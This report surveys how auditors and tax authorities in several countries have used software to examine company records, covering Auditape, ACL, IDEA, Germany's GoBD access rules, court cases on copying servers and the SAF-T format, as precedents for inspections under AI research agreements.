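# Auditors' and tax authorities' analysis software on company systems as a precedent for AI treaty inspections

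## How auditors and tax inspectors came to analyse company data with software

A financial audit is an independent accountant's examination of a company's published accounts. A tax audit is a government's check that a company has reported and paid the tax it owes. Auditors and tax officials used to read paper books for both. From the 1960s companies moved their books onto computers, and auditors and tax officials began using their own programs to read the records, recalculate the totals and pick out entries that need explaining. Accountants call any audit procedure that uses software a computer-assisted audit technique, or CAAT. In this report, the host is the company being examined, and the inspector is the outside auditor or tax official who examines it.

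### What each audit tries to establish

The National Bureau of Standards' *Features of Seven Audit Software Packages* (1977), a US government guide for computer professionals, describes an external auditor as a member of a firm of certified public accountants who examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they present its position fairly. US law requires publicly owned companies to have such audits periodically. The company hires and pays the firm, but those who rely on the auditor's opinion are mostly outsiders, such as investors, lenders and regulators. External auditors test only some transactions and accept errors too small to affect their conclusion, a threshold they call materiality, so their opinion does not guarantee that every figure is correct. Many companies also employ internal auditors, who work for management and examine efficiency as well as the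 accounts.

An American auditor has no power to seize records that a company withholds. But an auditor who cannot form an opinion has to explain why in the audit report, and a company that needs investors will usually open its files to avoid that.

Tax officials work for the treasury and do not need a company's consent to examine its records, and the company has no say in which official comes. Under section 7602 of the US tax code, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may examine any books, papers, records or other data that may be relevant to whether a return is correct or how much tax someone owes, and it may summon the person who holds them. If the company refuses, the IRS asks a federal court to enforce the summons. The Justice Department (1984) wrote in a brief that the IRS then has to show only that it has a legitimate purpose, that the inquiry may be relevant to that purpose, that it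 does not already have the information, and that it has followed the required administrative steps. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 81-205* (1981) warned that a company that negligently failed to keep its computer records could owe an extra 5 percent of the underpaid tax, and that willful failure was a crime carrying up to a year in prison.

### One sale through the books

Suppose a furniture maker sells forty desks to a law firm for $12,000, on credit. The warehouse ships the desks and the company sends an invoice, a document showing what the buyer owes and for what. The bookkeeper then makes a journal entry, a dated record of which accounts a transaction changes and by how much. Every entry has two equal sides. Here $12,000 goes to accounts receivable (money that customers owe) and $12,000 to sales revenue. If the desks cost $7,000 to make, another entry moves $7,000 out of stock and into cost of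 sales. When the law firm pays, cash rises by $12,000 and accounts receivable fall by the same amount.

The ledger holds the same entries sorted by account, so the receivables account shows every credit sale, every payment and the balance still owed. A company with many customers keeps a subsidiary ledger with an account for each customer, and a general ledger with a single control account for the total. That total should equal the sum of the customer accounts. At the end of the year, the company uses the general ledger's balances to prepare its financial statements and, after adjustments, its tax return.

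The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 71-20* (1971) describes how a typical computerized company of the time kept its accounts. Clerks punched each day's transactions onto cards, and the computer collected a month's transactions on magnetic tape. At the end of the month, it used the tape to print the journals and subsidiary ledgers and produce summary totals for the general ledger. A large company today uses an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, software that keeps accounts, orders, stock and payroll together. Once someone records a shipment, the system can write the journal entries itself.

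Inspectors want an audit trail, meaning the ability to follow a transaction from its source to the final figure. A company that wants to impress investors is tempted to invent sales, so auditors often work back from the ledger to the invoice and shipping record to check that a recorded sale happened. Tax officials often work forward from the shipping record to the ledger, because a company that wants to pay less tax is tempted to leave sales out.

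### Around the computer and through it

Anyone who could read could follow an audit trail on paper, but nobody could read one directly from tape. A National Bureau of Standards guide distinguished two responses. Auditing "around the computer" meant comparing inputs with outputs and ignoring the processing in between, so inspectors ran no code of their own. Auditing "through the computer" meant examining the processing as well. An auditor could read a program of a few hundred instructions line by line, but reading one with tens of thousands was hopeless. The guide also noted that an auditor who needs computer specialists to see the records loses some independence.

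The solution was generalized audit software, a ready-made program that can read many companies' files and run standard audit tests on them. The accounting firm Haskins & Sells developed one of the earliest, Auditape, in 1965 for its own audits and later licensed it to clients and others. According to the master's thesis *A comparative analysis of Haskins and Sells' "Auditape"* (1972), the large American firms each built such a system independently during the 1960s.

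*Generalized Computer-Audit Programs* (Porter, 1969) describes Auditape, a tape of audit routines in machine language. The auditor, who didn't need to know programming, filled in specification sheets. These were turned into punched cards that specified what the routines should select, calculate and print. The computer's operators received an instruction sheet. The system ran only on certain compatible computers. The paper also describes an older approach, used in audits of stockbrokers. A conversion program, different for each client's type of computer, put the client's files into a standard format that one set of audit programs could read. The Standard Audit File for Tax (SAF-T), a common export format that the OECD designed later, uses the same idea.

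Government auditors adopted Auditape quickly but soon found it limited. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US federal government, first used a computer as an audit tool in 1969, according to its *From Auditape to Computer Assisted Audit Techniques* (1976). It ran Auditape on duplicate tapes of the Federal Housing Administration's records of homes the agency had acquired, leaving the original tapes untouched. But Auditape was incompatible with the agency's computer, so the GAO began to write its own programs. It included accounting routines from the agency's software, after analysing them thoroughly. This analysis was important because an inspector who borrows the host's calculations without checking them will reproduce the host's mistakes.

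The IRS had the Auditape program by 1968, according to Finkenaur's *Expert systems in the tax department*. In a February 1970 article, excerpted in The Tax Adviser (2020), IRS deputy commissioner William H. Smith still described the work as an experiment. He liked the program because it saved examiners from searching through voluminous printouts.

Audit software needed companies' tapes, and some companies did not want to hand them over. The IRS had ruled in 1971 that tapes, disks and punched cards used in accounting are records that a taxpayer must keep. That position was tested when a revenue agent summoned the Continental Corporation's machine-readable records of general expenses and losses for 1971 and 1972, including magnetic tapes that the summons identified by number. The company's secretary refused to provide them, according to the trial court's opinion in *United States v. Davey*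 (1975). In September 1976, the appeals court ordered enforcement without conditions in *United States v. Davey* (1976). The IRS later quoted the court's view that there was "no conceivable reason" to let companies escape scrutiny by keeping their records on computers.

### Equity Funding

During that dispute, a fraud at the Equity Funding Corporation of America embarrassed the accounting profession much more. The company sold a package in which customers bought mutual fund shares, borrowed against them, and used the loan to pay for life insurance. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) reconstructed the fraud in its *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975). From about 1964, Equity Funding's staff entered loans in the general ledger that no customer had taken out. From 1969 they also invented insurance policies and passed them on to other insurers.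 Those insurers paid cash worth about 80 percent of the first year's premium for each policy but expected to receive the premiums in later years, so staff invented more policies to raise the money. By the end of 1972 the group's life insurer showed $3.2 billion of insurance in force, of which about $2.1 billion was fictitious. The parent company filed for bankruptcy in April 1973. Investors lost $300 million, according to Fortune's *Those daring young con men of Equity Funding* (2025).

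The press called it a computer fraud. The committee preferred "computer-assisted", because staff had prepared the main false entries by hand and used the computer mostly to produce supporting detail. For the 1972 audit, for example, staff needed a list of individual loans that would add up to a false ledger total. They had the computer print the genuine loans repeatedly until the sum matched, and hid the repetition by leaving off the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. Every line came from a genuine loan, so an auditor who picked one could see a real loan file. When the auditors asked a bank to confirm that it held $24 million of nonexistent bonds, the request went to a mail drop with a name much like that of a real Chicago bank, and a company officer apparently signed the reply.

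The committee concluded that auditors did not need computer techniques to catch any of this, and that customary procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud. Some discount seems fair here. This was the profession judging its own standards, and the committee did not look into what Equity Funding's auditors had actually done. (A federal jury convicted three of the accountants involved in May 1975.)

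The committee has a strong case on the loan listing, though. It wanted the auditor to prepare the list, or control its preparation, with full names and numbers, and to compare the total with the ledger. Staff had never falsified the individual loan accounts to match the ledger. About $61 million of the loans, or 61 percent, were fictitious in 1972, so an accurate list would have totalled roughly $39 million against a ledger total of about $100 million. Either a clerk with an adding machine or Auditape could have found that gap, so the tool mattered less than the fact that the host had made the list.

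Other parts of the fraud were harder to detect. The AICPA conceded in its report that forgery, collusion and unrecorded transactions can defeat even the most extensive audit. Better software does not obviously change this, because a program can test every record in a file and still miss a transaction that nobody recorded.

### ACL and IDEA

In a thesis at the University of British Columbia, *Feasibility study of computer-based auditing*, Wu (1973) reported that auditors were using more than thirty audit packages. Wu surveyed 301 firms in Canada and the United States to find out whether it made sense to replace these packages with one "Audit Command Language", or ACL, that would combine and extend their functions. Wu judged it feasible so long as the cost stayed below the benefits, though the survey could not determine the cost. A later paper in *Communications of the ACM*, *ACL: a language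 specific for auditors*, presented the language as a prototype that auditors could use interactively. The language became a product through Harald Will, who founded ACL Services in Vancouver in 1987 and, according to the magazine Baseline, built its analytic engine around an algorithm that his father had devised in 1972.

The other well-known package, IDEA, was developed by an inspecting body, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, which wanted a point-and-click tool for auditors who were not programmers and found that none existed. Caseware (2025), which now sells IDEA, says it bought all the rights in 2000. According to Compact's *Fifty years of IT auditing*, such standard packages spread when computerized accounting became commonplace, with ACL first and IDEA a little later.

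These programs let auditors examine more of a company's data. An audit consultant at a Louisiana health insurer told Baseline that he used to check 30 employees and could now check the whole company. The Journal of Accountancy argued that an auditor who tests entire files does not need to extrapolate from the errors in a sample. That is true only of the records in the file, and the file may be incomplete, as it was at Equity Funding.

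Audit software can run on either the client's computer or the auditor's, according to ACCA's *Auditing in a computer-based environment*, a guide for accountancy students. The IRS does both. Its computer audit specialists, revenue agents with extra training in large computer systems, analyse big data files that taxpayers send them. But the IRS's current staff manual, *Computer Audit Specialist Program (CAS)* (2026), tells them to ask whether taxpayers will voluntarily let them use the company's computers, because the equipment suits the records and the company's staff know the data.

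### A similar task for AI agreements

People who design international agreements on AI have begun to need similar software. Some proposals to delay the development of superintelligent AI would control the supply of chips and also prohibit certain AI research, because better algorithms can keep AI advancing even when computing power does not grow. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asked how governments could check compliance with such a ban. Watching for large computing clusters would miss much of the prohibited research. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known AI models took fewer than eight high-end AI chips (or the equivalent) to develop, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. One proposal is therefore to have software examine the code, experiment logs and research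 documents of companies that declare themselves to the inspectors.

An inspector at an AI company would face much the same situation as an auditor. The records are on the company's machines, there are far too many to read, and the company may have reason to hide something. The records are also what an AI company guards most closely, because a rival who saw a training method could copy it, and under an international agreement the inspector may come from a rival country. The comparison is weaker for the secret projects that Scher also worries about, since a laboratory that no one knows about is the extreme case of an unrecorded transaction. For declared companies, auditors and tax authorities have some sixty years of experience with software, and they had to answer three questions that AI inspectors would also face. The first, on access, is whether the inspector gets a copy of the records,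 a view into the company's system, or a program running inside it, and how much the inspector may see. The second, on trust in the software, is how the inspector can know that the company has not rigged the result, and how the company can know that the program does only what it is supposed to do. The third, on confidentiality, is how to keep the company's secrets safe once an outsider's software has read them.

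## Deciding what inspectors may see and where the analysis runs

Before an inspector can test anything, someone must decide which records the inspector may see and whose computer will run the analysis. Financial auditors negotiate both with the company because they cannot compel it. For tax audits, the law settles much of this in advance, and German law is unusually detailed. Germany's finance ministry, the Bundesministerium der Finanzen, set out the rules in *Grundsätze zur ordnungsmäßigen Führung und Aufbewahrung von Büchern, Aufzeichnungen und Unterlagen* (2019), a circular German accountants call the GoBD.

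### Which records are open to inspection

A German tax audit begins with an audit order, a notice stating which taxes and years the officials will examine. Electronic access does not widen that scope. The Bundesministerium der Finanzen (2024) repeated in its amendment of the circular that every form of access must stay within the particular audit.

Within that limit, officials may examine the records that tax or commercial law requires the company to keep, including the general ledger, the payroll and the register of fixed assets. They may also examine the systems that feed those records, such as tills, electronic scales and taximeters. This applies even if the company runs its software in the cloud. An official checking payroll tax can ask for the general ledger as well as the payroll. E-mails can also be covered, as *Digitale Aspekte von Betriebsprüfungen, GoBD & Co* (Hruschka, 2025) lists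 them among the business letters that a company must keep and present. But a company need not keep the draft of a business letter that it never sent.

In Germany, the company is the first to apply this standard to its files. It identifies which of its systems hold records it must keep, sorts the data in them, and keeps the relevant part ready for officials. Tax advisers call this the right of first classification. The ministry's reason is that companies' operations and software differ too much for one list of records to suit them all.

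The obvious danger is that a company will classify whatever it wants to hide as irrelevant. Officials have two ways to respond. They can ask for the documentation of the company's systems, including descriptions of the tables, the fields and the links between them, and use it to check what the company left out. If the company has misclassified something, they can demand access to it afterwards. The ministry gives the example of a shop that supplies only the daily totals from its till while the individual sales sit in an archive. In another example, a company hands over a few selected ledger accounts and keeps back the rest. (Officials also refuse reports that the company has already filtered, because they cannot check them.)

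This should work well enough against a company that is careless or doing the minimum. It is weaker against a dishonest one, because the company also writes the documentation. If a system appears in neither the data nor the documentation, officials have nothing to contest unless they learn of it some other way. Equity Funding's fraud depended on a list that the host had prepared, and a host that classifies first prepares something similar.

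The company also bears the consequences of disclosing too much. It has to arrange its data so that officials can reach only what they are entitled to see, and officials may use anything it discloses by accident.

In the United States, by contrast, the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 98-25* (1998) requires a company with assets of $10 million or more to keep all its machine-readable accounting records unless the IRS agrees that it can keep fewer. The company can propose records to discard, but it has to explain why they will never matter to its taxes, and the IRS can refuse. An agreement does not normally cover accounting systems the company adds later or subsidiaries it later buys.

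A German company therefore limits the data first and auditors can object afterwards, whereas an American company needs the IRS's agreement before it limits anything. The American default seems better suited to an inspector who distrusts the host, but it requires more storage and paperwork. The IRS estimated in 1998 that about 3,000 companies and other taxpayers would each spend an average of 40 hours a year on these agreements and on reporting lost or damaged records.

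### Three ways into a German company's records

Once the officials know what they may see, they choose among three forms of access, which Germans call Z1, Z2 and Z3. Suppose the furniture maker from the earlier example is German, and officials want to find every delivery it never invoiced.

With direct access (Z1), an official searches the records on the company's computer, using the company's software. For example, the official might filter the year's deliveries in the ERP system for those with no invoice number. The company has to show the official how the system works, provide a read-only login to all the records open to inspection, and make sure that the official cannot change the data or the system. The official may use any analysis function in the system, even one the company never uses, but may not use any other hardware or software, so no inspector's code runs anywhere. The ministry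 reads this as ruling out remote queries, such as logging in from the tax office.

With indirect access (Z2), the company's staff run the analysis to the authority's specification, and officials read the results. The officials would describe the list of uninvoiced deliveries they want, and the furniture maker's staff would produce it. The code again belongs to the company and runs on its system. Officials can demand only analyses that the system can already perform, so the company does not have to write or buy new software. It does have to supply people who know the system, and how much of their time officials may take depends on circumstances such as the company's size.

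With data handover (Z3), the company gives the authority a machine-readable copy of the records, with the descriptions needed to interpret them. Officials load the copy into IDEA, a program that tax authorities use throughout Germany, on their own machines and match deliveries to invoices however they like. They may not download the data or copy the company's backups themselves, so the company always makes the extract. Since 2024 the ministry's rules have also allowed delivery through an online exchange platform. Officials can ask for the data when they send the audit order, before the audit begins.

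The ministry amended the rules again in July 2025, mainly to deal with electronic invoices, according to Pagero's *BMF publishes second amendment to the GoBD*. Under the current rules, as summarized in VATupdate's *German Finance Ministry Updates GoBD for E-Invoicing Compliance Effective July 14, 2025* (2025), a company must provide exports, or read-only access with tools that it or its IT provider already uses. German officials therefore still don't bring software to the company's machines.

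The authority chooses among the three forms of access and may combine them. Its choice has to be proportionate, but the company cannot veto it. An official who notices a gap in a file the company handed over can use the company's terminal to look for the missing records in the live system. A company that knew in advance which form of access officials would use could prepare only that one.

The company also pays for giving access. The ministry treats this as an ordinary business expense and does not excuse a company whose software cannot produce a proper export. A company that changes software must keep the old hardware and software running unless it moves the data to a system that can perform all the same analyses. If an audit has not begun by the end of the fifth calendar year after the change, the company need only be able to hand over the data. Deloitte's *Digital Tax Audit* warns that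 even a minimal set of licences for an old system can be a substantial burden. It adds that German subsidiaries of foreign groups have particular trouble, because the parent chooses the software and the export functions designed for German rules often exist only in the German version. Deloitte advises companies on such matters, so it has some interest in making them sound hard, but the ministry also concedes that handing over data can cause companies considerable problems.

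### Who chooses in France, the United States and Britain

French companies must first give tax officials a copy of their file of accounting entries, according to BOFiP's official guidance, *Contrôle des comptabilités informatisées* (2017). Officials can carry out simple operations on that file. For further processing, article L47 A of the Livre des procédures fiscales, the French code of tax procedure, allows three arrangements much like Germany's. Officials can do the processing on the company's equipment, the company can do it for them, or the company can supply copies for officials to process themselves. The main difference is that in France the company chooses, as the law firm CMS explains in *Traitements informatiques et contrôle fiscal*.

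The officials first tell the company in writing what they intend to investigate, and the company replies in writing with its choice. A model letter published by CREDAF (2016), an association of French-speaking tax administrations, lists the three options and asks the company to strike out those it does not want. A company that chooses to do the processing itself must deliver the results electronically in a prescribed format.

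If the host can choose where the analysis runs, a company that fears leaks can keep its data on its premises, and one that dislikes having officials at its terminals can send them a copy. But a company with something to hide may choose to run the analysis itself and adjust the results. French officials can partly guard against this because they already hold the file of accounting entries and can compare the results with it, though only for what the file contains.

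Companies may also have less choice in practice than they appear to. In *Mise en œuvre de la procédure de traitements informatiques*, CMS observes that strictly applying a 15-day time limit can push companies to let officials do the processing on site, presumably because some cannot prepare the copies or run the analysis themselves in time.

American rules give the IRS the widest claim on a company's computers. *Rev. Proc. 98-25* requires a company to provide the resources the IRS considers necessary to process its records, including hardware, software, terminal access, computer time and staff. A company can ask for concessions, such as limiting the IRS's work to off-peak hours, moving the records to another medium or supplying equipment from a third party, but the IRS decides whether to grant them. The company also may not accept a contract or software licence that would restrict the IRS's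 use of the accounting system on the company's premises, so it cannot object that its software supplier forbids outsiders to use the program.

A German official at a company's terminal must use the company's software, whereas IRS specialists write their own programs. The IRS tells them in its staff manual to compile, test and debug these programs on the agency's equipment as far as possible before running them. The specialists also ask companies for the use of their computers, so an IRS program can run on a company's machine. Of the four countries' arrangements, this is the closest to what some people propose for AI companies. It is hard to tell how often IRS programs still run on company computers. Much of the manual's wording dates from the age of mainframes and magnetic tape, and the specialists now work mainly on files that taxpayers send them.

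The manual also calls the use of the company's computer voluntary, while the 1998 procedure requires the company to provide it. The two are compatible if the IRS requests this use but believes it could require it.

British law differs in letting officials examine how a system works as well as what it contains. Under section 114 of the *Finance Act 2008* (2008), an authorised person may obtain access to any computer used in connection with a relevant document, and may "inspect and check the operation of" that computer. The staff manual of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, gives the example of an official who doubts a figure and may need to check how the company configured the system that produced it, and how different settings would have changed the result. A company could, for instance, have altered a till system's settings to leave out some sales.

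HMRC's *EM2809* interprets this seemingly broad power cautiously. To see documents stored on a company's system, officials must ask the person the company has authorised to operate the computer to bring them up. They are not entitled to demand access to the system themselves. Only a suitably trained official or outside consultant may check how the system works, and they need the owner's permission to operate it. They may change settings only with the owner's knowledge and agreement, and must reverse the changes as soon as the check is over. HMRC's *CH218400* adds that a request for help should not unduly burden the business.

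The table below compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the code runs | Who operates it | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: direct access (Z1) | Company's system, using the company's software | Tax official, with read-only access | Tax authority |
| Germany: indirect access (Z2) | Company's system, using the company's software | Company's staff, to the authority's specification | Tax authority |
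| Germany: data handover (Z3) | Authority's machines, using IDEA | Tax official | Tax authority |
| France: processing by officials on site | Company's equipment | Tax official | Company |
| France: processing by the company | Company's equipment | Company's staff | Company |
| France: copies | Authority's machines | Tax official | Company |
| United States: use of the company's computer | Company's computer, which may run IRS programs | IRS specialist, with help from company staff | IRS, which first asks the company to volunteer |
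| United States: data files | IRS's machines | IRS specialist | IRS, sometimes at the company's request |
| Britain: check of a computer's operation | Company's computer | Company's operator, or a trained specialist with the owner's permission | HMRC decides whether to check, and the owner decides who operates |

### What each arrangement costs

When officials work at the company's terminal, the records stay on the company's system. The company has to train the officials and create a login that shows them neither too much nor too little, which may be difficult in a system built for other purposes. The officials have to learn unfamiliar software at each company, and they can run only the analyses it supports. They also have to trust the software. If the company has rigged it to hide certain sales from certain users, a read-only login will show officials the rigged version.

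If the company runs the analysis, the officials don't have to learn its system, and the least data is exposed because they see only the results. But the company's staff have to do the work, and they learn what the officials are looking for. A furniture maker that receives a request for uninvoiced deliveries knows which records to alter, and its own employees produce the answer. The officials can reduce this risk by asking for several analyses of which only one matters, or by checking a few results against the original documents.

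Data handover gives inspectors the most freedom. They can run any test, repeat it and follow up on what they find without revealing their suspicions, and they can use the same tools at every company. But they have to store large files safely, and they depend on the company to make a complete extract. The company has to prepare that extract and then loses physical control of the copy. A furniture maker can probably accept this because its ledger would be of limited use to a competitor, but an AI company's experiment logs could be very valuable to one.

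Running the inspector's program on the company's machine combines some of these advantages, because the records stay on the premises and the inspector still chooses the tests. But the company has to let code it did not write run on a system its business depends on, and the inspector has to rely on a machine the company controls. Tax authorities have mostly avoided these problems by using the company's software or taking a copy of the records.

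### How courts have limited copying

Copying a disk causes hard disputes about scope, because the copy includes everything stored alongside the relevant records. The European Court of Human Rights dealt with such a dispute in *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013). Bernh Larsen Holding, a company in Bergen, shared a server with several other companies, one of which, Kver, owned it. The server held the companies' archives and private e-mails of people who worked for them.

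In March 2004, officials who were auditing Bernh Larsen's accounts for 2001 demanded a copy of everything on the server. The company offered them access and the passwords but refused to let them copy everything. Kver also refused. The officials then announced that they would audit Kver as well and ordered it to hand over all its electronic data. As a compromise, the companies handed over a backup tape, which the authorities kept sealed until they had decided on the companies' complaint. The tape held 112,316 files. The companies said that only a minor part of them was relevant to the audit of Bernh Larsen, and the Norwegian government did not dispute this.

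Norway's Directorate of Taxation gave the companies part of what they wanted, but it upheld the demand that Bernh Larsen hand over the server or give access to it. It cancelled the audits of Kver and another company that used the server, because the law did not let officials audit one company to collect information about another. It also confined the officials to the areas of the server that Bernh Larsen used and allowed a representative of the company to be present during the search.

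The companies appealed, and in 2007 the Norwegian Supreme Court ruled against them by four votes to one. The majority reasoned that officials look through an archive to find out whether it contains anything relevant, so the company's opinion of what is relevant cannot bind them. If several companies share an archive but keep their areas clearly separate, officials may enter only the area of the company under audit. If the archive is mixed, and officials would have to rely on the company to tell them what belongs to whom, they may demand access to all of it.

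The companies then argued in Strasbourg that the demand violated their right to respect for home and correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. According to a copy of the court's summary in LawEuro's *Factsheet*, it agreed with the Norwegian courts, which had put weight on the efficiency of tax audits. Two judges dissented in an opinion reproduced by Lexploria. They accepted that companies ought to organise their data so that officials can separate it, but did not think Norwegian law allowed officials to copy the whole server and read it in their own offices. They pointed out that the Norwegian Supreme Court had admitted that the statute did not directly answer the question.

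The majority is surely right about mixed archives. Otherwise, any company could keep officials out by sharing a server with another company. The dissenters have a stronger case about where officials should read the files. Bernh Larsen had already offered access on its premises, and officials could have searched there without taking away thousands of irrelevant files. Whether that would have worked depends on how long they needed and whether the company could have altered the server in the meantime. A sealed copy guards against alteration but exposes more data than a search on site.

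In April 2026, a committee of the Norwegian Supreme Court ruled by two votes to one that tax officials may also, in certain circumstances, copy and review the contents of a person's own mobile phone during a tax audit if the phone is likely to contain business information. Raa and Matre describe the case in *The Norwegian Supreme Court clarifies when the tax administration may access personal mobile phones*. It involved a man who managed one of the companies under audit and chaired the boards of two others. As with the server, the presence of private data did not bar officials from the business data.

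A British court went further and let officials take the computers. On 4 February 2009, HMRC officers arrived unannounced and without a warrant at the premises of Glenn & Co, and removed a server and 19 desktop computers to examine their hard disks. They returned 18 of the desktops the next day and the rest the day after, according to the magazine Taxation (2010). The company challenged the removal and lost. Section 114 had extended the meaning of "document" to anything that records information, according to Mondaq's *Dramatic extension of HMRC powers confirmed*, so officers who were allowed to remove documents could also remove computers.

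HMRC now tells its staff to reserve removal for the most serious cases and to keep a computer only as long as a specialist needs to copy the relevant material. HMRC set these limits itself and could loosen them without going back to court.

These decisions protect the host less than one might expect. Officials may not invent an audit to reach a third party's data, and in Norway they must respect an archive that the companies have clearly divided. Otherwise, the courts have tended to expect the host to separate the data. Under this approach, an AI company that kept its permitted and disputed research on one server would have little ground to object if inspectors asked to look at both.

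### When a company refuses

Fines for refusing access are mostly too small to deter a large company with something valuable to hide. A British business that obstructs a check on its computer, or does not give reasonable help, faces a £300 penalty under section 114. In Germany, the fine for failing to provide any of the three forms of access can reach €25,000, according to Deloitte.

HMRC, Britain's tax authority, has a stronger option when a business refuses to produce its records during an authorised inspection. It says its officials can copy the data and, if necessary, remove the computer, though a tribunal should have approved the inspection first. Only then may a trained specialist operate the machine without the owner's permission, and the specialist must keep any changes to the minimum needed to copy the data.

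The IRS proceeds more gradually. When records are missing or incomplete, staff first ask a company officer for a letter explaining what happened and what the company has done to recreate the file, according to the IRS's *4.47.2 CAS Technical and Procedural Information* (2026). A written warning may follow, and then a Notice of Inadequate Records, a formal finding that the company has not kept proper books. In bad cases staff can recommend civil penalties or refer the company for criminal investigation. Failing to provide computing resources can bring the same notice and penalties as failing to keep the records. This procedure gives companies time to correct honest mistakes, but it also gives dishonest companies time to prepare a false explanation.

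The more serious threat in several countries is that the authority will work out the tax without the company's help. Under a French tax instruction published by the law firm Lexing, a company that refuses to choose one of the three processing options, or takes too long to choose, is treated as opposing the audit, and the authority may then assess the tax itself. Without this rule, a French company could stall by delaying its choice. In Norway, an assessment at the authority's discretion is the main consequence of refusing to cooperate, according to the Supreme Court's majority in the Bernh Larsen case.

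German law normally presumes that properly kept books are correct. A company loses that presumption to the extent that it fails to deliver data in a legally prescribed digital format, and the tax authority can then make its own assessment. Deloitte notes that this applies even if the company's financial auditors have approved its accounts without reservation.

An estimate of this kind works because tax is a sum of money. Officials who cannot see the furniture maker's sales can still estimate them, perhaps from the timber it bought or the profits of similar firms, and send a bill. If the estimate is too high, the company has a reason to produce its records. Inspectors checking a ban on AI research could not estimate a violation this way, because an AI company's refusal to open its logs would not show whether it had done the research. The parties to an agreement would have to decide beforehand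 on the consequences of a refusal, for example whether to treat it as a breach in itself.

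## Getting the records in a standard form and checking that they are complete

When a company hands over a copy of its records, officials first have to work out what each table and column contains, because companies can record the same kind of sale differently. DStV's *BMF-Entwurf einer Buchführungsdatenschnittstellenverordnung* (2026), a statement by the German association of tax advisers, describes many such differences. Some bookkeeping programs store a customer's country as a full name and others as a two-letter code, and sometimes the country appears only in the address. Small firms often enter a customer's first name and surname as one piece of text, and many give incoming invoices no number of their own.

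A program that looks for gaps in invoice numbers must be given their exact location in the data, whereas a person can usually guess what a column means. If every company arranges its data differently, officials have to adapt the program each time and may make mistakes. With a standard format, each company's software supplier writes the conversion once, and officials can run the same program on every file.

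Auditors of stockbrokers used the same idea in the 1960s, but wrote the conversion programs themselves. Under a standard format, the host usually owns the conversion program and runs it on its own system. The inspector's code runs later, on the inspector's machines, so it can process only what the host's program has exported.

### The Standard Audit File for Tax

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published the first version of the Standard Audit File for Tax (SAF-T) in May 2005. It covered the general ledger, customers and suppliers, and their invoices, orders and payments. The OECD's *Guidance for the Standard Audit File* (2010) introduced version 2.0, which added stock and fixed assets (long-term property such as machinery). On the same day, the OECD published an inventory of tests that tax auditors perform and that companies could run on themselves.

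Version 2.0 has five data areas:

- the general ledger, with its journals
- accounts receivable, with the customers, their invoices and their payments
- accounts payable, with the same records for suppliers
- fixed assets, with their depreciation and revaluation
- inventory, with the products and their movements in and out of stock

A sale by the furniture maker would therefore appear as an invoice, a journal entry and a record of desks leaving the warehouse, and officials can compare the three.

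The OECD published the format in XML, a way of writing data as text in which a pair of labels surrounds each item. A simplified extract with invented data might look like this:

```xml
<Customer>
  <CustomerID>C-0172</CustomerID>
  <Name>Vogt Legal</Name>
</Customer>

<Invoice>
  <InvoiceNo>5001</InvoiceNo>
  <InvoiceDate>2026-01-05</InvoiceDate>
  <CustomerID>C-0172</CustomerID>
  <NetTotal>2850.00</NetTotal>
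</Invoice>
```

A program can read a file in the standard form without knowing anything about the system that produced it. It can also check that the parts of the file are consistent. For example, if an invoice refers to customer C-0172, the customer list must contain a customer with that number. The OECD calls such rules constraints and uses them to detect incomplete files. They work properly only on a full set of data, because an extract may leave out some or all of the customer list.

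A file is invalid if it lacks a mandatory field. But some accounting systems don't record everything the format requires, so the OECD lets software fill a mandatory field with a placeholder such as "not available". In Norway, a company that doesn't have a customer's or supplier's postcode or city can enter "NA", but the upload fails if the field is blank. A file can therefore pass every format check and still contain little information.

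The OECD acknowledged that auditors may still need to check the original records, and that working out the tax may require information the file does not contain. It also recognised that some industries need additional data and that a customised export may suit a large multinational better. The format also treats details such as a customer's name as fixed for the whole period, so companies need another way to record any changes.

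### How countries changed the format

SAF-T is a recommendation, and each country that adopts it writes its own version. The OECD marked the places where a tax authority can add fields. An authority can also drop an optional field or make it mandatory, but if it drops a mandatory one, its version is no longer compatible with the standard. The OECD warned that departures from its format would create work for companies that sell accounting software internationally.

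Microsoft, whose business software can produce the file, says Norway's version is based on SAF-T 2.0. The first Norwegian version, finished in March 2016, was much narrower than the OECD's. It covered the general ledger, the customer and supplier ledgers, and the fixed data needed to read them.

National versions of the format also change. Norway has required a new version since January 2025 that is not fully compatible with its predecessor, although companies can still use the old one for earlier years. An official examining records from 2023 to 2025 may therefore need software that reads both. According to Comarch, a software supplier, Bulgaria replaced its technical specifications from April 2026, three months after the first companies became subject to the requirement. The same test therefore works for every host only within one country and one version of the format, and only if each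 company has matched its accounts correctly to the standard ones. When a company uses accounts or tax codes in an unusual way, Norway makes the company or its accountant responsible for completing that match.

### Filing on a schedule or on request

Norwegian companies send the file only if the tax authority audits them, according to the Norwegian Tax Administration's *SAF-T Financial*. Companies with digital accounts have had to be able to produce the file since 2020. Those with a turnover below 5 million kroner are exempt unless their accounts are available digitally. The administration's *Questions and answers* adds that companies normally upload the file through Altinn, an online portal, and that it does not replace the tax return.

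Portugal made SAF-T compulsory in 2008 for companies that pay corporate income tax, and routinely collects much of the data. Lourenco explains in *SAF-T in Portugal, a decade of tax data standardisation* that companies report their invoices monthly and send accounting data annually, which the tax authority uses to fill in part of their annual return. They also report shipments of goods in advance. According to VATupdate, Poland has also adopted SAF-T, and some countries have replaced the value added tax (VAT) return with a SAF-T filing.

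Bulgaria, which started in January 2026, combines the two approaches. KPMG (2025) explains that companies send ledger entries, invoices and payments by the VAT return deadline, and fixed asset data with the annual tax return. They send stock records only if the authority asks. About 470 large companies had to file first, with January data due by 2 March, according to VATupdate (2026).

A company that files late faces a fine of 5,000 to 15,000 leva (roughly €2,600 to €7,700), doubled for a repeat offence. VATupdate reports that companies can correct monthly files until the end of February 2027. KPMG (2025) earlier described a narrower rule that let them correct only the files for the first six months.

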